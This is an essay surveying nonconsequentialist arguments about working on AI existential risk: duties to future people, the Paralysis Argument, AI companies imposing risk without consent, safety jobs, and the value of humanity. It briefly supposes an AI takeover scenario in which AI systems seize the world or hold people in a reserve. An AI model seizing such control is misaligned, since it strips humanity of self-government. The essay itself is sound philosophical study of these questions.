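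The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects even the narrower principle. She thinks people must help others often enough but may choose how, even when the best option would require little sacrifice. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, responds with the case of a man whose finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. The man doesn't press it, explaining that the rescue wouldn't advance the cause of music, to which he is committed. Chappell thinks the man's refusal is plainly indecent.

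That seems right, and it is a serious problem for such a lax view of beneficence. But again, the person in the water already exists. Chappell thinks this makes no difference in principle, because if we can avoid creating a miserable life for the sake of the person who would have lived it, we can also create a happy life for the sake of the person who would live it. A defender of the Non-Requiring View+ could accept that both are moral reasons but deny that both can require anything.

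Chappell's other reply is that a reason can be decisive without creating a duty. Good people want to act well, not just do the minimum required, so they will care about doing much more good rather than less. This reply addresses what someone has most reason to do, but not whether she may refuse to do it. Mogensen could accept much of it, since he ends his paper by suggesting that work for the future may serve "the highest good".

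They would still disagree about how reasons add up. A commenter on *In defense of stakes sensitivity* raises Mogensen's point that value might add up across people while reasons for action don't. In that case, there could be only a weak reason to do something with superb consequences. Chappell finds it incoherent to think one ought to do something while hoping one will fail to do it.

### Whether distant people count for less

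In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) defends duties *to* distant people, which don't depend on adding up the value of their lives. He imagines that people today can either limit climate change that would badly affect people in two thousand years or secure trivial benefits for themselves. Floris holds that choosing the benefits would be wrong even if a later generation repaired the climate in time. He infers that the wrong takes place now, and that distant people must already have rights as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He answers the non-identity problem by arguing that these rights don't depend on which individuals come to exist.

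But Floris thinks expected people have weaker rights than living people. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, much as an opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them does. He concludes that actual personhood gives living people a higher moral status. When equally weighty interests conflict, those of living people take priority, so money that could limit climate change should go to living people who can't get enough to eat. Serious future interests can still outweigh trivial present ones. This rules out the view that the far future is always *the* most important consideration, but allows a moderate longtermism that treats it as *a* key priority.

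Floris lists AI misalignment among the dangers to distant people, but his theory doesn't easily cover extinction. His main cases are about how well future people will live, and a right to decent living conditions doesn't obviously include a right to be born. Their status also depends on how likely they are to exist, so a high enough risk of extinction could deprive them of the status that would give them a claim to protection from it.

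In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that people have reason to care less about the far future, and AI safety is one of his examples. He assumes that a good life includes goods such as friendship, art and achievement, and that the goods of life in a million years will be unrecognisable to us. He thinks it is inauthentic to devote ourselves to promoting goods we can't imagine, because we can't appreciate them. He compares it to praising a soup after losing one's sense of taste. He also argues that our contribution to such distant lives would be largely accidental and so would add little meaning to our own, just as a sperm donor finds less meaning in his biological daughter's good life than the mother who raised her does.

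Riedener doesn't turn this into a fixed discount, because a large enough future population would outweigh it. He claims that a life guided entirely by the far future would be alienating, and that nobody has to live that way. He still thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety, and also help Ukraine for the sake of Ukrainians alive now.

The argument has limited force against most work on AI risk. Riedener counts anyone living in the next couple of hundred years as a contemporary, and an AI catastrophe this century would end or prevent many of those lives too. Someone can authentically care whether her grandchildren's generation grows up.

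### The Paralysis Argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) derive a far more demanding conclusion from constraints on doing harm. Most nonconsequentialists think that reasons against harming people are stronger than both reasons against allowing harm and reasons to benefit people. Suppose you would get a dollar for rolling enchanted dice that are about as likely to kill someone as to save a life. On standard nonconsequentialist views, you ought not to roll them.

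Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up and drives a car, which causes some fatal accidents and prevents others, and the effects spread with each generation. The original driver has no reason to expect to cause more deaths than she prevents, but the deaths she causes count more heavily against driving than the deaths she prevents count in favour of it. Almost everything people do has effects like these, so it seems that they should do as little as possible.

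MacAskill and Mogensen regard that conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the principles that lead to it. They also reject some easy ways to avoid the conclusion. Appealing to other people's intervening choices doesn't always work, because one shouldn't sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if a competitor would. Appealing to the obscurity of the causal route doesn't work either, because someone who knows that pressing a button will kill a spectator does harm by pressing it, even if they have no idea how the machinery works.

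MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to answer the paralysis argument by pointing out that it weighs distant harms against near-term benefits. If an act aims to improve the whole long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction, its benefits may be on the same scale as its harms. Such acts could then be permissible, but little else would be. To escape paralysis, they write, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

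They concede that this reasoning "at best yields permissions", so it doesn't establish a duty to work on existential risk and leaves people free to do nothing. Ruling out doing nothing would require a duty to benefit future people, and Mogensen questioned the usual argument for such a duty in *Staking Our Future*, published the same year. The two papers are consistent, because future lives might justify the unforeseeable harms that long-term work causes without requiring anyone to do the work.

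It is doubtful that we are even permitted to act for the sake of future lives. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* contains the objection that, by MacAskill and Mogensen's own reasoning, acts that make a long human future more likely are almost certainly wrong. A rough calculation suggests this is a problem for small contributions. Suppose humanity will probably survive anyway, one future person in fifty will die early, and causing a death counts twice as heavily as allowing one. Suppose also that a researcher's work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that her actions eventually change the identity of everyone born.

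For every million future people, her work adds one expected life, but it also turns about 20,000 early deaths that she would have allowed into deaths that she has indirectly caused. Unless causing a death is less than 0.005% worse than allowing one, the extra weight of those deaths exceeds the gain, and she would do better to stay at home. A longer future doesn't help, because it increases the gain and the number of those deaths in the same proportion.

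More plausibly, the argument misapplies the constraint on harm. In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might cover only harms that people intend or use as a means, which would exempt the supermarket driver, who does neither. But most nonconsequentialists think it is wrong to run someone over on the way to rescue five others, even though that death is only a side effect. Chappell suspects that their intuitions depend mainly on how vivid the victim is, which would be a poor basis for any constraint.

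Nonconsequentialists who apply constraints only to intended harms would therefore need another explanation of the roadside death. But they could go to the supermarket without devoting their lives to posterity, and the Paralysis Argument would give them no special reason to work on AI risk.

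## Wrongful risk, past generations, the value of humanity, and virtue

Nobody can foresee the deaths in the Paralysis Argument, but some of the people who build AI have warned that it could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Nonconsequentialists can object to taking that risk with other people's lives, regardless of how many people might live in the far future.

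### Imposing a risk without consent

It is generally wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. A company that builds an AI system it may be unable to control exposes everyone to such a risk, and almost nobody has consented. Unless the company has some other justification, it wrongs the people it endangers, even if the system turns out to be harmless. Similarly, someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the chamber is empty.

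Each person has their own complaint, so this argument doesn't add up the value of lives. The strength of the complaint depends on the size of the risk, at least if Frick is right to discount claims by probability. A company that raises everyone's risk of death by one in a billion gives each person only a weak complaint. If it raises the risk by one in a hundred, it imposes a risk that no decent government would knowingly let a chemical plant impose on its neighbours.

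One worry is that the principle forbids too much, including flying, since airlines don't ask permission from everyone who lives under a flight path. One answer is that people may impose small risks on each other through a practice that benefits them all, as driving does. But AI companies can give the same answer. Suppose advanced AI would add one percentage point to a woman's risk of dying in the next decade, but would also remove two points by curing diseases. She would be safer with AI, so it is hard to see what her complaint would be.

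Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this, and they would differ from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer has much more to gain from faster medical research than a healthy child. Benefiting people also isn't the same as having their consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would save the patient's life. Societies can't get unanimous consent for every dangerous technology, but they can leave the decision to governments that answer to the people at risk. A company that decides how much risk the rest of the world should bear has neither their consent nor the approval of such a government.

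*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people who want to build artificial general intelligence bear the burden of proving that its risks are manageable, though it does not call for a ban. Its evolutionary argument is that general intelligence may have been bad for our species overall, so we shouldn't assume that an artificial version is worth having. A nonconsequentialist can place the burden of proof on developers without this speculative premise, because developers are the ones putting other people at risk.

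Governments may also have duties here. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for an international obligation to regulate AI. It accepts that AI systems that improve themselves might reach diminishing returns and stop, but holds that it would be imprudent to rule out an "intelligence explosion", in which they rapidly become far more capable than people. If that is right, uncertainty about disaster doesn't excuse a government for doing nothing.

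An AI developer can fulfil its duty not to impose the risk by stopping. A programmer in advertising already fulfils it, since she isn't building anything dangerous. If she has a reason to work on AI risk, it is a reason to prevent other people's wrongdoing, and most nonconsequentialists think such reasons are weaker than reasons not to do wrong oneself. For example, she must keep her own promises, but she needn't spend her life getting strangers to keep theirs.

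In the 2022 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested a way to strengthen the bystander's reason. He said that if a group of people killed everyone through negligence, that would be incredibly unjust as well as harmful, so it is important to prevent the injustice too. Mogensen agreed. If an asteroid and an AI system were equally likely to kill everyone, and equally easy to stop, Wiblin's point would favour stopping the AI system. It probably wouldn't make a large difference, though, because the injustice seems a small addition to 8 billion deaths. Consequentialists can also accept Wiblin's point because, as Mogensen noted, they can hold that injustice makes an outcome worse.

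### Safety jobs inside AI companies

Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company is no longer a bystander. Suppose she tests new models for dangerous abilities. If the company fixes the problems she finds, it imposes less risk on everyone. But her work may also help it release models sooner, and her presence may reassure regulators who ought to be worried.

Whether she wrongs anyone seems to depend on how much risk she adds and how much she removes. If every person is safer because she took the job, none of them has much of a complaint against her, even if the company's project is reckless. A mechanic who joins a haulage firm with dangerous trucks and repairs their brakes doesn't wrong other drivers. But she would wrong them if she signed a safety certificate for a truck her manager wouldn't let her inspect, even if somebody else would have signed it in her place. A safety researcher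 who signs a risk report she doesn't believe is in much the same position.

This standard is more permissive than that of George, the chemist in Williams's example, who objects to taking part in weapons research at all. It is still hard to meet, because the researcher has to judge the balance honestly while the company pays her salary and perhaps while she owns some of its shares. The job also gives her new duties. An outsider who learns of a dangerous release has a reason to campaign against it, but an employee whose work is part of the release may have to refuse to do that work.

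These questions are a good test of a claim Mogensen made in 2022. He thought that constraints on harming people for the greater good weren't practically relevant to charitable giving, and suspected that they weren't relevant to any issue at the forefront of effective altruism. He seems right about people who donate to independent safety research. But the constraints do seem relevant to someone at an AI company that justifies building a dangerous system by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, because the company is proposing to endanger people for the greater good.

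Constraints soon mattered elsewhere in effective altruism too. Wiblin had given stealing money to donate to charity as an example of something almost everyone in the movement rules out. Two months after the interview was published, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Consequentialists also condemn the fraud, so the case doesn't favour either theory, but it suggests that constraints matter outside thought experiments.

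### Debts to past generations

Mogensen also mentioned an argument from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. If everyone dies, nobody will be able to put right the wrongs of the past. Reparation is one of the duties on Ross's list. It binds particular people and institutions, such as a state that took land or a family that grew rich from slavery, and extinction would prevent them from fulfilling it.

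This gives them a reason to want humanity to survive, but it is a strange reason to work on survival instead of making repairs. A man who owes his neighbour $1,000 has to stay alive to repay her. But if he has the money now, he should hand it over, and she could reasonably complain if he bought a smoke alarm with it. She might feel differently if the alarm also protected her house, as AI safety work would, but she could still fairly say that he should have bought it with his own money.

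Some people think those who have benefited from an injustice owe more to its victims, or to the victims' descendants, than to strangers. Mogensen couldn't recall a publication that used this argument against effective altruism, but he had heard it in discussion and took it seriously. He thought it wasn't decisive against helping the global poor, because they may have been unjustly impoverished by an international economic system that benefited rich countries. He thought it was a stronger objection to work on the long-term future, which is harder to describe as compensation. Someone whose wealth comes from a past injustice may therefore have a stronger duty to help its living victims than to support work on AI safety.

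Past generations may also have claims on us. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard imagine that humanity unanimously decides to cause its own extinction. On some plausible views this would wrong nobody, since everyone alive agrees and nobody else will exist. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that it would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. If this is right, the duty to our forebears falls on nearly everyone, since nearly everyone has benefited from such sacrifices.

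Finneron-Burns makes two objections in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022). She thinks the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. Suppose a woman died resisting an invasion so that her grandchildren could live in freedom, and they did. It isn't obvious that an extinction 80 years later would waste her sacrifice. Finneron-Burns also thinks the argument relies on the unsupported assumption that coming into existence benefits people. Without that assumption, extinction doesn't deprive the unborn of anything the sacrifice was meant to give them.

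Kaczmarek and Beard have replied that someone who makes a sacrifice for another person entrusts that person with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. That seems too strong. If a father works nights to put his daughter through medical school and she becomes a painter, he may be disappointed, but she probably doesn't wrong him. She would more plausibly wrong him by gambling away the tuition money. Being careless with AI and losing everything that earlier generations built seems more like gambling the money away, so the argument is more convincing against reckless developers than against a programmer who would rather do something else.

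### The value of humanity itself

The deaths of 8 billion people would be terrible. But as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, and he asks why that should matter so much.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, proposes that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it into the future. People often value species in this way. Someone who cares about tigers wants them to continue to exist, but she needn't want as many as possible. Frick contrasts this view with the familiar idea that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. His view therefore suits people who see no moral reason to create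 extra happy people but still think extinction would be a great loss.

The value of humanity gives everyone a reason to prevent extinction, but it's unclear how strong that reason is. Longtermists can multiply a one-in-a-million reduction in risk by trillions of lives. If what matters is that humanity continues, not how many people it contains, there are no trillions of lives to multiply by. A project that slightly raises the chance of saving humanity is then supported by only a tiny fraction of humanity's value, and a single dying patient might have a stronger claim.

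It is also unclear what would have to survive. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people think of humanity as simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, independent of its members, and she notes that Frick does not say what its survival would consist in. Suppose AI systems took over the world and kept a few thousand people comfortably in a reserve. The human species would survive, but most people would think that humanity had lost something it ought to have kept. Frick's view can explain this only if what we should sustain includes people's ability to run their own affairs.

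Owen Clifton raises a similar problem for utilitarians, according to Queen's University. Failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if humanity would otherwise have had a utopian future, but not if the future would have been dystopian. Yet a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, presumably if it had enough people. Frick's view doesn't rely on counting happiness, but Frick still needs to explain why we shouldn't be just as keen to sustain humanity in a dystopia.

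In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues from what people already care about. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that everyone on Earth will die 30 days after they do. He expects that many activities would then seem less worthwhile, such as researching a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop. In a passage reproduced in Boston Review, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us in one sense than our own. People can lead lives full of value while knowing that they will die, but would find it much harder if they knew that humanity was about to disappear.

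On this account, someone without children or any interest in population ethics may still have a stake in preventing an AI catastrophe. One difficulty is that most people care about their work even though humanity will die out eventually whatever we do. But the cancer researcher only needs there to be patients and doctors in 50 years. Toby Handfield similarly argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. Such reasons give little support to prolonging the species for a billion years, but they do support preventing an extinction that could come this century.

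### Whether extinction might be good

Handfield also thinks that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, and some philosophers suspect that they already do. Mogensen discussed these philosophers' arguments in a second interview with 80,000 Hours, which Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded on 3 December 2025.

The most common argument is about animals. Many farmed animals seem to have lives so bad that it would have been better if they had never existed, and there will be more of them as long as people keep farming this way. Mogensen replied that people may stop factory farming, just as they prohibited slavery almost everywhere, fairly suddenly and recently. Human activity has also reduced the number of wild animals, but whether that is bad depends partly on whether their lives are good, which he thinks is very uncertain.

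The argument about farming seems to rely on the principle that enough bad lives can always outweigh any number of happy ones. Mogensen gave an argument against this principle. Suppose that some number of wonderful lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living. Suppose also that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of lives that are *slightly* bad. Then, given some technical assumptions, enough wonderful lives can make up for any number of slightly bad ones. He suggested that farmed shrimp might have slightly bad lives, if they are only barely conscious. But he warned that people should be suspicious of such a convenient conclusion, and his argument also wouldn't cover animals that suffer intensely.

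Other arguments rely on extreme suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the citizens' happiness depends on the misery of one child, and a few citizens leave because they want no part in it. Readers who sympathise with them may conclude that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering that is bad enough. If so, and if some future lives will contain such suffering, it would be better for all sentient life to end. Mogensen showed in an earlier paper that some attractive assumptions imply that some suffering can't be outweighed. One of them is a principle the farming argument also needs, so rejecting it would help against both arguments. He admits that rejecting it may also seem repugnant.

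Mogensen concluded that we should still think extinction would be very bad, though with somewhat less confidence. He added that an AI takeover would be a poor way to help animals. Factory farming would probably end, since AI systems wouldn't need to eat meat. But a system that turned the planet into factories would destroy wild animals along with people, and one with values unrelated to ours would probably be indifferent to those animals' welfare. He wasn't sure whether wild animals would be worse off under a civilisation of AI systems.

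Nonconsequentialists can also give an answer that doesn't depend on the value of the outcome. It is wrong to kill a man because he will eat thousands of chickens, and a passer-by who sees him drowning shouldn't consider his diet when deciding whether to save him. Likewise, even if a world without people would be better, living people would still have a claim not to be killed by a reckless company.

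### Virtue

Mogensen offered only "some guesses" about virtue ethics, which treats good character as the central concern of ethics. He cited Rosalind Hursthouse's criterion that the right acts are those a virtuous person would typically do, and that they are right for that reason. Using this criterion to decide whether to work on AI requires an account of which traits are virtues. Neo-Aristotelians say that virtues are the traits people need in order to flourish as human beings. Mogensen wasn't certain which traits those are, so he was unsure what this view implies about effective altruism.

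He also had a hunch that effective altruists agree more about which traits are good than about which acts are right or which outcomes are best. One of his examples was the "scout mindset", a disposition to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes. He may be right, but two people with a scout mindset can still disagree about whether AI matters more than malaria.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, thinks researchers have made too little use of virtue ethics in this area. He suggests that gratitude to past generations, compassion and fairness towards future ones, and solidarity with the rest of humanity could all motivate people to protect the future. He also cites Jonathan Schell, who opposed nuclear weapons partly out of something like parents' love for the children they bring into the world, extended to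 future generations and all life.

Ord applies the idea of virtue to humanity as a whole. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast about his book, he compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, so we may be a fifth of the way through our lifespan. Governments rarely look more than two elections, or eight years, ahead. Scaled to a human life, that is about eight hours, so humanity is like a teenager who risks the rest of his life for the sake of the rest of the day. Ord calls this a lack of patience and prudence, which he calls "civilizational virtues".

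One objection is that humanity may not be able to decide anything, whereas a teenager can decide to be more careful. Sandberg concedes that a world of competing states has too little control over its collective behaviour to be fully autonomous. But he points to agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that institutions sometimes let humanity act together for good reasons. He counts the responsible development of technology as a civilisational virtue and gives AI governance as a current example. Ord allows a more modest reading, on which talk of humanity's virtues is just a useful way to diagnose its weaknesses. Even on that reading, someone has to work on correcting those weaknesses, and diagnosing them doesn't establish who should.

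Individual virtues are not much more specific. Compassion is at least as good a reason to treat malaria as to study AI, and a nurse who has never thought about existential risk is no less virtuous for that. Virtue has clearer implications for people who are already involved. An executive who believes that his product might kill everyone, and rushes to release it before a competitor does, is reckless and perhaps vain. Someone with the right skills who sincerely believes that a catastrophe is likely within a few years, and never considers helping, is a little like a sailor who notices a leak and goes back to his routine work. How much the sailor is at fault depends on what he believes about the leak and whether he could do anything to stop it.
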